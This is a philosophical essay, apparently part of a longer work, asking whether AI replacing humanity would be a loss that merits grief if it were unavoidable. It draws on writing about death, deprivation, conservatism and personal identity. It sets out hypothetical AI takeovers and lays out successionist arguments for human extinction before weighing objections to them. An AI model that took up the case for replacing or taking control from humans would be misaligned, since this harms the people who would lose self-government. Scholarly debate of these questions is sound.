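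Suppose that the critic's values are correct, that the minister's vote in 2029 is the last chance to prevent replacement, and that something like the developers' promises makes it obligatory that AI not replace humanity. If personal duties require ability and Vranas is right about impersonal ones, the claims below stop being true at different times.

| Claim | 2028: avoidable | 2035: unavoidable but not settled | 2045: settled |
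|---|---|---|---|
| Some government has a duty to prevent replacement | Can be true | False | False |
| It is obligatory that AI not replace humanity | True | Can be true, though it is obligatory for nobody | False |
| Peaceful replacement is 40 worse than continuation | True | True | True |

Even in 2045, some related impersonal obligations may remain. If a dog strays into the courthouse at noon, it is no longer obligatory that the building be free of dogs all day, but it is still obligatory that it be free of dogs after noon. Similarly, a law that requires human control at all times could make it obligatory that humans regain control by 2060, even if nobody can make that happen.

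The ideal "ought" lasts longer than Vranas's impersonal obligation. On Bradley's account, a person in 2045 can truly say that humans ought still to have their place, because people stating ideals can treat worlds that history has ruled out as live possibilities. Her statement is then very close to the comparison in the last row of the table, which is as true in 2045 as it was in 2028. Whether being 40 worse than an unreachable future is a loss worth minding is a separate question.

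## Whether missing an unreachable good is a loss

Even if a peaceful replacement is 40 units worse than human continuation, that may be nothing to be upset about once continuation is impossible, since almost any outcome is worse than some impossible alternative. Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about death, which nobody can escape either.

In *Death* (1970), Nagel argued that if death is bad for the person who dies, it is bad because it deprives them of life. McMahan, in *Death, Killing, and War*, reports a broad consensus that some account of this kind must be right. But Nagel saw a serious difficulty in deciding how possible a good must be for missing it to count as a misfortune. Keats died in his twenties and Tolstoy at 82, and people generally regard only Keats's death as tragic. Perhaps they object only to evils added to the inevitable. Near-blindness is no misfortune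 for a mole, and Nagel thought it wouldn't be one for humans either if it were our natural condition. Mortality is our natural condition, so perhaps dying at 82 isn't a misfortune.

Nagel was inclined to think that missing an unreachable good is a loss. People already know the goods that death takes from them, unlike a mole, which can't appreciate vision. He also imagined that everyone would inevitably die after six months of physical agony. Inevitability wouldn't make that prospect any less unpleasant, and he asked why a deprivation should be different. If people usually lived to a thousand, everyone would think it tragic to die at 80. Nagel suggested that dying at 80 may be just as tragic now, but far more common.

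If Nagel is right, the replacement of humanity could be just as bad when nobody can prevent it. But he treats being deprived of something like being in agony, and critics have questioned that comparison.

### The plane crash and the lamp

The philosopher Fred Feldman proposed a formula for how good or bad an event is for someone. Draper (1999), in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, discusses it at length. It can be written like this:

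Value of event P for person S = (value for S of S's life if P happens) − (value for S of S's life if P doesn't happen)

Feldman imagines dying in a plane crash on the way to Europe. His life as a whole would then be worth 500 to him. If he survived the trip and enjoyed his retirement, his life would be worth 1,100. The value of the crash for him is 500 − 1,100 = −600, and he concludes that it would be a terrible misfortune.

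Draper accepts Feldman's subtraction but argues that an event can have great comparative disvalue, meaning that things would have gone much better without it, and still not merit any distress. Anyone who failed to find Aladdin's lamp today missed three wishes from an all-powerful genie. Their life would have been far better with the lamp, so Feldman's formula gives the failure an enormous negative value, yet it would be silly to be upset about it. Draper reserves the term "genuine evil" for things that merit distress or some other negative emotion.

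Unreachable goods are a serious problem for someone who thinks an unavoidable replacement would still be bad. She values human continuation at 100 and a peaceful replacement at 60. But she might value a future in which nobody ever falls ill or dies at 10,000, and she isn't upset that humanity will miss it. If continuation is just as unreachable, why should she be upset about missing the extra 40? Under this objection, replacement can still be worse than continuation, as the ranking of possible worlds implies, but nobody has reason to mind.

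A successionist would face the same objection in a world where nobody could ever build a thinking machine. She might rank AI succession 40 points above human continuation, but it would be odd for her to mourn its absence.

### Goods that were likely to arrive

Draper compares missing the lamp with missing a long-awaited trip to Barcelona with one's dearest friends because of unexpected jury duty. Missing the trip is much less bad, at least on Feldman's formula, but disappointment is fitting, in the sense that the missed trip merits it.

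Neither the traveller's hope of going nor the fact that something prevented the trip explains the difference. If a man spent his life hoping to find the lamp, his misfortune would be the time he wasted looking, not his failure to find it. If someone offered $1,000,000 to the first person to climb Everest barefoot, the cold would prevent anyone from winning, but Draper sees no misfortune in that.

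Draper thinks the difference is that the trip was very likely to happen. Someone who picks the wrong lottery numbers should be only mildly disappointed, because winning was so unlikely. If she picks the right numbers and then drops the ticket down a storm drain, she has suffered a misfortune, because by then she was about to collect the money. Draper proposes that severe disappointment is fitting, other things being equal, if two conditions hold:

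1. A person is highly likely to receive a large benefit, knows this, and hopes to receive it.
2. An event prevents her from receiving it, and so from having a life that would have been much more valuable for her.

"Likely" refers to objective chance, like a fair coin's one-half chance of landing heads. A barefoot climber who is merely convinced he will reach the summit doesn't meet the first condition. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Draper is somewhat inclined to think that severe disappointment would also be appropriate for a sweepstakes finalist who loses after having a one-in-three chance of winning $1,000,000.

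Feldman's death in the crash meets both conditions. Whether replacement meets them depends partly on when it became unavoidable. Suppose humanity had a 90% chance of keeping its place until the minister voted down the treaty in 2029. Then people who knew the odds and hoped humanity would keep its place are like the woman who dropped her ticket, provided that replacement makes their own lives much worse. But if replacement has been certain since the first computers, humanity was never likely to keep its place, and Draper's principle gives nobody grounds for disappointment, however much they hoped.

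The phrase "other things being equal" also matters. Draper imagines someone who expects a huge inheritance from a gravely ill aunt they have never met, but the aunt unexpectedly recovers. Disappointment would be unfitting because it would mean having hoped for her death. A successionist could argue that disappointment about replacement would also be unfitting if replacement brings vast numbers of AI systems with excellent lives into existence.

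But the aunt is already alive and would lose her life, whereas AI systems that nobody ever builds lose nothing. Nagel makes the same point about the children Beethoven never had. Their absence may have been sad for Beethoven or for the world, but it wasn't a misfortune for them. A person can therefore hope that humans keep their place without wishing harm on anyone. By the same reasoning, critics of replacement have to accept that it doesn't harm the human generations it prevents from existing. If there is a loss, either people who exist at some time suffer it, or it makes the world as a whole worse.

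### Losing something one already has

Draper replies to Nagel's example of the six months of agony that agony by its nature involves distress, while being deprived of something doesn't. Draper knows of no deprivation that is both impossible for any human to avoid and unquestionably a genuine evil. It is easy to find deprivations that no human can avoid and that aren't evils, such as not being omnipotent or being unable to leap over tall buildings. So the view that such unavoidable deprivations don't merit distress isn't obviously mistaken.

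Draper isn't sure this is true, though. Draper is somewhat inclined to say that if all humans inevitably lost the ability to enjoy anything for the last six months of their lives, it would be appropriate for them to be troubled by this. This example is better than Nagel's because it involves no pain, only the absence of something good.

Inevitability is less of an obstacle to calling a missed good a loss when the person affected couldn't have prevented the outcome but others could. Draper mentions a woman in a deeply sexist society who will inevitably miss the chance to develop her talents. Her resentment is fitting even though she can't change her society, because she ought to have had that chance. The shopkeeper in Lima is in a similar position if the minister and the companies could have prevented replacement and she couldn't.

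To deal with the stronger kind, Draper distinguishes disappointment from sadness. Disappointment is fitting when someone misses a benefit that was likely to come, and sadness when she loses something she is attached to, whether or not she ever had a chance of keeping it. A man whose mother dies at 97 can hardly be disappointed that she didn't live longer, but it is no surprise that he is sad.

Draper defines a loss as being permanently deprived of a benefit one has already received. Nobody has ever had Aladdin's lamp, so nobody can lose it. But death takes away the people, places and things a person is attached to. Draper argues that sadness is a fitting response to the prospect of this loss, even when it is unavoidable.

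The philosophers Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer had suggested, more simply, that losing a good seems worse than never having it because people miss what they are used to. The dead don't miss anything, so this wouldn't make death bad. Draper answers with a story about seeing a dear friend for the last time. A spell will make Draper forget her, and someone else will immediately take her place in Draper's affections. Draper would still dread losing her, despite feeling no pain afterwards and having a new friend to enjoy. This is persuasive, since most people would refuse to swap a friend for an equally good one even if they knew they would never notice.

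A further objection is that ordinary losses hurt because the attachment continues afterwards, whereas death ends the attachment too. Draper replies that a person who desperately wants not to lose her beloved doesn't get what she wants if death removes the desire. Followers of Epicurus also object that it is foolish to become attached to things that can't last. Draper replies that people who avoid attachments may well have poorer lives, because attachments give most lives much of their meaning. Draper admits that this is little more than a suggestion, but still concludes, with some doubts, that death at any age is apt to be a serious evil.

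The argument works better for replacement than for death in one respect. People who live through a peaceful replacement are still alive afterwards and attached to what they have lost, so the first of these two objections doesn't apply.

It works less well in another respect, because only someone who once had a good can lose it. People alive now may lose their say in how their countries are run. Somebody born thirty years after the replacement never had that say, so in Draper's sense she hasn't lost it. One could answer that humanity has lost it, but it is unclear whether humanity, as distinct from individual humans, can have benefits or attachments. It seems safer to say that the older generation lost its say and the younger one lacks it.

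### How much of the forty is like the lamp

The critic's 40 points may therefore cover very different things. Suppose 10 come from things people already have and are attached to, such as governing themselves, and the other 30 come from a human future lasting millions of years. If humanity cannot continue, the 10 are a loss in Draper's sense and merit sadness, but the 30 merit disappointment only if such a future was once reasonably likely.

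An *endless* human future is the clearest example of something like the lamp, because humanity never had any real prospect of lasting forever. That doesn't mean it wouldn't be worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Nagel with Bernard Williams, who thought it good that people aren't immortal because nobody could stay meaningfully attached to life forever. His reason doesn't apply to an endless human future, because each generation could start afresh.

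McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life*, would describe the 30 points differently. He imagines someone who badly wants to travel to distant parts of the universe. In his view, being unable to go is a misfortune for this person, but nobody pities him because pity depends on what people can reasonably expect given the circumstances of human life. Draper doesn't call missing the lamp a misfortune. They differ over the word, but on either view it would be a mistake to grieve over an endless human future as people grieve over a death.

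McMahan also doubts that losing a good is always worse overall than never getting it. In one of his stories, two old men, Faust and Fred, have had equally good lives. Faust drinks an elixir that gives him the body of an eighteen-year-old, but a bus kills both men on the first day of his new life. Dying is worse for Faust, who had a second youth ahead of him. But McMahan thinks Faust is no more unfortunate than Fred overall, because Fred never got the elixir.

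This is plausible if both men's lives contained the same amount of good. But it leaves out what Draper thinks matters about loss. If Faust had spent ten years of his second youth with a new wife and then lost her, his life would have contained more good than Fred's, but he would also have more to be sad about. Similarly, a species that has governed itself for a long time may have more to mourn than one that never did, even if its history has been better.

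### When it would have happened anyway

Feldman's formula raises a second difficulty for people who think an unavoidable replacement would be a loss. Suppose an AI system built by company A takes over from humans in March 2040, and a system built by company B would otherwise have done so in April. By the formula, A's system deprives people of only one month of human control. The same would be true of B's system if it had taken over instead and company C's had been a month behind. So whichever company's system takes over, that company can claim to have taken almost nothing, even though humans no longer run the world.

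McMahan discusses this problem using deaths that would have happened anyway. In one example, a soldier named Ivan shoots and kills a young cavalry officer during the charge of the Light Brigade. If Ivan had missed, a soldier named Boris would have killed the officer a few seconds later. Compared with that outcome, the officer lost only a few seconds of life. McMahan finds this conclusion unacceptable, since we would naturally say that the officer lost many years.

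In other cases, the nearest alternative does seem to matter. A bus kills Schmoe, who is thirty and healthy, and Joe, who is slightly younger. An autopsy shows that Joe had a disease that would have killed him within two months. Being hit by the bus therefore seems less bad for Joe than for Schmoe. If a bystander had known about the disease and could have saved only one of them, it would have been better to save Schmoe, other things being equal.

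McMahan explains the difference by asking what would have happened without the whole chain of causes that led to the death. The chain that led to Ivan's shot includes the battle and the Crimean War. Without the war, Boris wouldn't have been aiming at the officer either, so the officer would probably have lived for decades. Joe's disease isn't part of the chain that led to the bus accident, so without that chain he would still have died of the disease within two months.

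Companies A and B look more like Ivan and Boris. If each is building its system because it fears the other, the race between them helps cause either takeover. The relevant comparison is then with a world without the race, and the loss may be much greater than a month of human control. An asteroid that was going to kill everyone in April 2040 would be more like Joe's disease, because it has nothing to do with AI.

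Joe's mother still has much to grieve about. McMahan imagines her asking how it can be less bad that Joe died in the accident, when everyone would have called it a terrible tragedy if he had died later of the disease. He thinks her grief is appropriate, but that its object isn't the accident alone. Joe's misfortune was to have no future, and the accident and the disease together ensured that. A second cause therefore changes how much of the loss we can attribute to the first, without making the loss itself smaller. The same would be true of humanity's replacement if the asteroid were on its way.

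### Where the chain of causes ends

McMahan's method requires a distinction between causes and background conditions. The war counts as a cause of the officer's death, but the oxygen that Ivan breathed doesn't. McMahan relies on intuition to distinguish them and offers no general account of the difference, which makes his method harder to apply to AI. The present race between companies is plausibly a cause of replacement, but it is unclear whether human curiosity is also a cause or only a background condition.

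If Sutton is right that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, removing the present race may only delay replacement. Replacement would then be more like the death of McMahan's Gerry, who has a heart attack at the limit of the human lifespan and would soon have died of something else. McMahan thinks that even Gerry suffers a misfortune, because ageing, disease and death together deprive everybody of a longer future. But there is less reason to grieve for Gerry than for Joe, because Gerry has had a fair share of life. We can't easily judge whether humanity has had its fair share, since we know of no other civilisations to compare it with.

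Someone might go further and claim that any species as inventive as ours would sooner or later build its own successors, so that a species that never did so wouldn't be humanity. McMahan's example of Genette has this structure. She dies young of an incurable genetic condition, and anyone born without the condition would have been a different person. There is no possible way for *her* to have lived longer. McMahan considers three responses plausible and doesn't choose between them:

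- Genette's death isn't a misfortune, because she had the longest life she could have had.
- We should compare her life with that of someone as similar to her as possible who lacks the condition.
- We should imagine that her condition had no effects, even if the laws of nature rule this out.

The first response is hard to believe when applied to a young woman who is dying. The other two allow that replacement could be a misfortune even if humanity could never have avoided it. They also don't make every missed good a misfortune that merits distress, since Genette can see that other people live to old age, whereas nobody has the lamp.

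Even if replacement were avoidable, a critic would have to compare it with what humanity could otherwise have expected, not with her favourite human future. McMahan objects to Nagel's appeal to imaginable possibilities because we can just as easily imagine a longer life that would have been miserable. He thinks we should ask what would in fact have happened and, where that was open, weight the possible goods by their probability. Suppose that without the AI race, humanity would have had a 70% chance of a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of a nuclear war that left it with a future worth 10. The weighted average is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, so a peaceful replacement worth 60 would be only 13 worse than what people could have expected. If the chance of war were 50%, the average would be 55, and replacement would be slightly better.

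The right comparison also depends on its purpose. McMahan describes Mort, who dies at thirty of a haemorrhage caused by cancer. If he had survived the haemorrhage, he would have lived a few more days in agony, so doctors deciding whether to prevent it should compare his death with those few days. But someone wondering how much to pity Mort should compare his death with a life in which he never had cancer. Similarly, an engineer at company A may need to know what company B will do if she resigns. From that she can learn what difference she can make, but not how much people lose if humanity is replaced.

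### Lamenting what is bad for nobody

Draper's lamp shows that something can be comparatively bad without meriting distress. Something may also merit distress without being comparatively bad. Timmerman (2016), in *Your death might be the worst thing ever to happen to you*, rejects what he calls the "Nothing Bad, Nothing to Lament Assumption", which holds that people should lament their deaths if, and to the extent that, death is bad for them. He suggests that each person should have two separate attitudes towards her death, one of which depends on when she can reasonably expect to die.

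Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, applies similar ideas to the end of humanity. He discusses a thought experiment by Samuel Scheffler in which everyone suddenly becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but there are no more generations. Timmerman argues that this needn't be bad overall for most people, because they could replace their lost projects with others at least as valuable, such as fighting global poverty. He thinks it could still be appropriate to lament humanity's end, for two reasons.

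One is that the world would turn out much worse than people had reasonably expected. Timmerman imagines overwhelming evidence that intelligent beings will soon appear on a distant planet and thrive for hundreds of millions of years. Then astronomers discover that a black hole will destroy the planet just before any of these beings exist. The destruction is bad for nobody, but indifference to the news would seem callous. Timmerman's principle compares what happens with what people were justified in expecting, so it doesn't imply that people should lament missing the lamp.

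This reason for lament doesn't favour humans over AI. The beings on the distant planet share none of our history, but Timmerman still thinks their absence is worth lamenting. If AI successors would have lives as good as the human lives people expected, the world may be no worse than expected. If the successors would have no experiences, replacing humanity with them would be much more like losing the planet's inhabitants. Whether replacement is unavoidable has no bearing on whether the successors would have good lives or no experiences.

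Timmerman's other reason concerns goods that people have built their lives around. In his example, the Griswold family spends years studying art to prepare for a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling and sightseeing instead and have a better holiday than they would have had at the museum, but it is still appropriate for them to lament missing the art. Similarly, a law student who has spent years hoping to become a judge might end up happier after AI takes over the courts and still have reason to lament that she will never be one.

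Both of Timmerman's reasons depend on what people were justified in expecting. A girl who grows up in the 2030s knowing that AI will replace humanity in 2040 never expects a long human future, so neither reason applies when she misses out on one. Draper's account of sadness can still apply to her, because she can become attached to a world that humans run even if she has always known it will end, just as children become attached to grandparents they expect to outlive.

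## Reasons for calling replacement bad, and which survive unavoidability

Someone can be attached to a world that humans run and still be wrong that its end would be bad. Critics who think human continuation is better than even a peaceful replacement can give several different reasons, and each depends on a claim about value that a successionist may reject.

### Better lives than ours

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues for human extinction from the premise that a future is good to the extent that the beings in it live good lives. Shiller assumes that people will one day be able to build artificial minds that resemble human ones in every way that matters morally, including the capacity for love and joy, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices. Ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires keep human lives well short of the best possible. Designed creatures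 could also get more good life out of the same land, energy and raw materials. Shiller concludes that the "good and decent thing" would be for humanity to replace itself with them.

Shiller's moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller defends it by comparison with climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small economic gain, even though the people who suffered for it would not otherwise have existed. Since the choice wouldn't make those people worse off than they would have been, the wrong seems to lie in choosing a future with less well-being. Shiller argues that it is then hard to explain why people should avoid lowering future well-being but have no reason to raise it.

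A critic who cares only about well-being has to show that the successors would live worse lives, and even that may not be enough. Suppose Earth's resources could support either 10 billion humans with lives worth 50 each or 30 billion artificial creatures with lives worth 20 each. Every creature would have a worse life than any human, but the creatures' total well-being would be higher, at 600 billion compared with 500 billion. Replacement would therefore be better if we judge by total well-being and worse if we judge by the average. Shiller doesn't choose between such views.

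Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, reaches a similar conclusion by pointing to human wickedness. He thinks evolution explains much of the worst human behaviour, including rape and the abuse of stepchildren, and concludes that education won't cure it. He would build machines with only humanity's good qualities, and then have humans die out. His evidence doesn't show that education must fail, because laws and upbringing can strengthen or weaken an evolved tendency.

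Dietrich gives more weight to the objection that machines with a purely scientific view of the world would feel no awe, and so would create no art or profound science. He replies that they would still face problems that seem unsolvable, such as why consciousness exists, and would come to wonder at them. He may be right, but the reply matters to him only because he agrees that art and science are worth preserving. His case for replacement would be much weaker if the machines behaved well but created neither.

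Dietrich also notes that 99.9% of all species that have ever lived are extinct, and infers that humanity will one day go extinct too. He bases his claim that extinction would be good on the harm people do to one another and to other species, not on this inference.

Unavoidability doesn't affect how well the successors would live, but it does limit how far a successionist can rely on Shiller. Shiller's proposal concerns successors that people choose to create and design to flourish, and it explicitly doesn't justify forcing replacement on people who don't want it. If nobody can stop replacement, nobody can refuse it either, and companies racing one another may not build systems that flourish. A successionist therefore has to show that the successors we would actually get would live well.

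### Successors that feel nothing

If AI successors had no experiences, it is doubtful that their lives could go well. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander writes that erasing consciousness from the universe forever would be a loss, "maybe a total loss". He hopes that anything intelligent enough to outcompete humans would have to be conscious, but thinks consciousness may occur in only a few kinds of useful information processing.

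Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational. They want humanity to survive, but they propose AI successors as a fallback in case something like climate change or an incurable virus brings it close to extinction. Robots would learn to imitate particular people, including their voices, tastes and affections. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that these robots probably wouldn't be conscious as humans are and so would preserve only part of the value of a human world. But the robots might treat one another well, and might even restart organic life from chemicals, so that conscious beings could eventually evolve again.

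In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary on the proposal, Erler doubts that unconscious successors would preserve much. Erler asks how many people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything they did, even if they became superb chess players or finished a novel that nobody would consciously read. Few people would, which suggests that such achievements have little value without experience. This objection doesn't undermine the hope that the robots could restart conscious life, because they would then be useful in the way a seed bank is, whatever their own existence is worth.

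Some theories of well-being imply that knowledge, virtue or satisfied desires can be good for a being that feels nothing. A successionist who accepts such a theory can reject the claim that replacement by unconscious successors would leave nothing of value. It is easier to reply that the successors would be conscious, and Erler agrees that this would make the case for creating them much stronger.

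Erler also worries that Lavazza and Vilaça are too quick to accept human extinction, since the resources for their robots might be better spent on preventing it. The robots look like an especially weak fallback against a hostile superintelligence, which might destroy them too. A friendly AI that could protect the robots could presumably protect humanity as well. But Erler concedes that it may be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case, and planning for extinction doesn't mean accepting that it will happen.

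Whether extinction can be prevented affects whether building the robots is the best use of resources. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that humanity will die out, and that the resources for the robots could instead reduce it to 8%. Let V be the value of humanity's future, and k the share of it that the robots would preserve. Prevention is worth 0.02V and the robots are worth 0.1kV, so the robots are the better investment only if k is more than 0.2. If nobody can prevent extinction, prevention is worth nothing, and the robots are the better investment if k is above zero. People who mistook a 10% risk for a certainty might therefore build robots when they should be trying to survive. But if humanity does die out and the robots take over, the world loses (1 − k)V whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

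### People who are alive at the time

Even if the successors would be conscious and happy, replacement could harm people who already exist, by killing them or taking away their control over their lives. Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious. According to a magazine report that Alexander quotes, Google co-founder Larry Page once accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander thinks even Page would want people to defeat the fleet if they could. He thinks this wish comes from basic rights to life, liberty and property, and is no more speciesist than it would have been racist for Native Americans to want to survive English colonisation.

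This is a good reason to call a violent replacement bad, but a successionist can agree and still recommend a peaceful one. In Shiller's version, nobody would have to die early. Each generation might be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company.

Loss of control is harder to avoid. The shopkeeper in Lima always had little control, as a successionist might point out, with only one vote among millions, but she and her neighbours could vote out a government that treated them badly. After a permanent handover they couldn't do anything similar. Even under a wise AI that looks after her well, she loses something if having a say is good in itself, though she may lose nothing if it is worth having only because it tends to protect people's interests.

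None of these harms would be smaller if nobody could prevent them. Whether replacement would also violate anyone's rights is less clear. An earthquake kills people without violating their rights, and perhaps the same is true of an AI system that isn't a moral agent. But companies that built the system knowing the danger might have violated people's rights, even if by then it was too late for anyone to stop the replacement.

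### Keeping a good thing when a better one is available

If the successors are conscious, live better than humans and harm nobody, a critic needs some other reason to object to the replacement. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's view with Michelangelo's statue of David. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed it and used the same rare material for a statue of Eve that everybody agreed would be more beautiful. Someone who cares only about how much beauty there is should want him to do it. Cohen thinks this treats David as a mere container for beauty. He thinks people should also value David as the particular thing it is, which gives them a reason to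 keep it even if Eve would be better. He distinguishes this from the value a thing has because of its relation to someone, such as a wedding dress's value to the woman who wore it.

Humanity could be worth keeping in both of these ways. Cohen considered whether to eliminate envy by genetic manipulation, and said he wouldn't want to remove all of humanity's bad features, because they are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures people cherish. This counts only partly against Dietrich's plan to keep the art and science and drop the vices, since it is hard to believe that rape and child abuse are part of what anyone cherishes.

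According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen accepts that a much better replacement may justify the exchange, but holds that people should still lament what they have given up. Suppose the successor world is worth 110 and human continuation is worth 100. Someone who cares only about the total would see replacement as a gain of 10, with nothing to regret. On Cohen's view, there is still a loss to regret despite the gain, because the extra 10 belongs to other beings and doesn't bring humanity back.

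If people can't keep humanity going, Cohen's bias no longer helps them decide whether to do so. But people can regret a loss they can't prevent. Humanity's end would also differ from failing to find Draper's magic lamp, because humanity already exists.

A successionist can reject the bias. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) accepts that people wouldn't swap their loved ones for others with whom they would have even better relationships, but suggests this only shows that love distorts people's preferences, perhaps fortunately. It objects to Cohen's turning the distortion into a principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) offers another explanation, that David's historical significance may be part of its value. Pugh and colleagues also think history matters a great deal, and that if Michelangelo had only just finished Eve, there would be much less reason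 to stop him destroying it to make something better. Humanity has a very long history, but if the 100 already includes that history, a successor world worth 110 is still better, and someone who cares only about the total has nothing to regret.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises a more awkward problem for critics of replacement. Suppose All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving, became a Christian rock record label, and the change could be reversed. Cohen would surely want to reverse it. But as long as the label had some value of its own, his principle would give people a reason to preserve the label and none to restore the college. Similarly, once an AI civilisation existed and had value, the principle would favour keeping it over restoring human rule.

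Nebel prefers a conservatism that covers only valuable beings for whom things can be good or bad, and that is based on concern for their good. This clearly covers the shopkeeper, but it covers humanity as a whole only if things can be good or bad for humanity itself, not just for individual humans.

### Taking humanity's side

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended people's special concern for their own species in "The Human Prejudice". According to the university teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, he held that humans as such have a claim on our attention and care that other animals lack. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post about an alien invasion, quotes "Which side are you on?" as the only question Williams thought would be left to ask.

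If the aliens are murderous, Alexander's appeal to rights already gives people a reason to fight, even if they feel no loyalty to their species. Williams's view matters more if the aliens are peaceful and would run the world better than humans do. A person could admit that they would run it better and still side with humanity, just as she might be sorry to see her family's bakery close even though the new one across the road makes better bread.

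Critics of Williams, including Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, think this kind of loyalty is too much like racism or sexism. Savulescu also objects that species membership is morally arbitrary. Shiller similarly warns that attachment to one's own kind has led to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams's conclusions against Singer and Savulescu. One can recognise that it matters whether someone is human without thinking that it always matters or that it outweighs everything else. But a racist could say the same about race, so a defender also has to explain why humanity deserves loyalty and race doesn't.

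The charge that it is prejudiced to call replacement bad has less force if replacement is unavoidable. Racism harms people mostly by denying them things, and someone who merely regrets a replacement she can't prevent denies the successors nothing. The charge still has some force, because regret can be ugly even when it is harmless, as when a segregationist mourns the end of segregation.

Samuel Scheffler, whose infertility case Timmerman discusses, connects people's attachment to humanity with their existing projects. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, describes another of his thought experiments, in which you will live a normal lifespan but know that a catastrophe, such as an asteroid collision, will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks this knowledge would be devastating. Many projects would lose much of their point, including the search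 for a cure for cancer, since nobody would be left to need one. The infertility case suggests that people's distress isn't only about the deaths of their own friends and children. They also think of a human life as having a place in a chain of generations.

The catastrophe in Scheffler's example is already unavoidable, since you know it will happen. Certainty makes the effect worse. If the asteroid had only a one in ten chance of hitting, a cancer researcher could keep working because it would probably miss.

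Danaher replies that artificial offspring could continue the chain. He thinks it matters that later beings share many human values and projects, but not that they share human genes. Robots could pursue knowledge, make art and relieve suffering, and might be less fragile than people. How far replacement would undermine people's projects still depends on the project. Danaher's reply is persuasive for astronomy, which machines could carry on after the last human astronomer had died. It is less persuasive for the cancer researcher, because robots don't get cancer, or for the shopkeeper if she hopes her grandchildren will take over the shop.

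*Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (University of Oxford, 2015) describes a 2015 lecture in which Scheffler traces concern for future generations to people's existing attachments and their disposition to preserve what they value. Nebel explains that this favours things that already exist because, on Scheffler's view, valuing something involves being attached to it, and people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with. People can't yet be acquainted with successors that nobody has built.

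This gives people another reason to regret replacement by something better. Two people who divorce may each have a happier marriage later and still have lost the one they had. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) bases the reason to preserve things partly on the pain of severing an attachment. Pain can't be the only basis if Draper is right to dread losing a friend even when a spell will prevent any pain afterwards.

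Scheffler doesn't think people have to value everything that is valuable, so on his view someone who isn't attached to humanity may lack this reason to preserve it. Alexander quotes a website promoting effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technological progress. The site's writers say they have "no affinity for biological humans". If they mean it, they may have nothing of this kind to lose. But that doesn't show that the shopkeeper has nothing to lose, just as a stranger's indifference to a marriage doesn't make its end less of a loss to the couple.

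### Whether some AI systems could be us

A successionist might reply that humanity wouldn't be gone, because the successors would be a new form of it. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, points out that people who warn of a risk to "us" rarely explain who "we" are, and asks whether "we" could include some AI systems.

Whether an AI system could be one of us depends on what kind of thing a person is. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, so no non-biological AI system could be one of us. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self. Supporters of this approach point out that if surgeons moved your brain into another body and your mind went with it, many people would say that you now had a new body. If minds require a biological brain, the psychological approach also excludes ordinary AI systems. If the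 right organisation of mental states is enough, a superintelligent system with the relevant kind of consciousness and mental continuity might count as one of us.

Sauchelli doesn't argue for either theory, but some of his examples count against the idea that "we" must be members of *Homo sapiens*. Suppose environmental damage leads our descendants to evolve into a new species that still speaks some of our languages and appreciates most of our culture. Few people would call that our extinction. An animalist can agree by including related biological species in "we". But if people survived a disaster by gradually replacing everything but the upper parts of their brains with artificial material, even this wider version of animalism would imply that they had gone extinct, which many people would find hard to believe.

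Erler also considers whether an AI system could continue a particular person's life. On some accounts of personal identity, a robot with enough of the shopkeeper's memories, beliefs and intentions might be the shopkeeper. If so, people could, in Erler's words, "survive human extinction", although Erler isn't fully persuaded by the assumptions needed for a person to survive without being conscious. Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems are any of us, because he isn't convinced that the laws of nature allow the relevant kind of consciousness in digital form.

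A takeover could still be terrible even if the successors really were us. The Spaniards were as human as the Incas they conquered, and that didn't make the conquest any less of a disaster for the Incas. Sauchelli accepts that a violent takeover could be a catastrophe even if some of us survived as AI systems. A successionist also can't use a takeover's unavoidability as evidence that the systems taking over are us.

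A critic who shows that machines would not be us still has to show that it matters whether "we" continue. Sauchelli discusses Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because people may care that human bodies are the ones achieving things. He objects that there should be a good reason for this kinship to matter. G. A. Cohen and Williams each suggest one, but animalism alone doesn't provide one. Dietrich could accept that machines would never be us and still think that the rest of life on Earth would be better off without us.

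## Grief and regret for what nobody can prevent

Suppose replacement would be bad for at least one of these reasons, and nobody can prevent it. People who are upset about it may hear that there is no point in grieving. That could mean that the loss doesn't merit grief, that nobody has a duty to grieve, or that grieving won't help, and each of these claims needs its own argument.

### Merit, duty and usefulness

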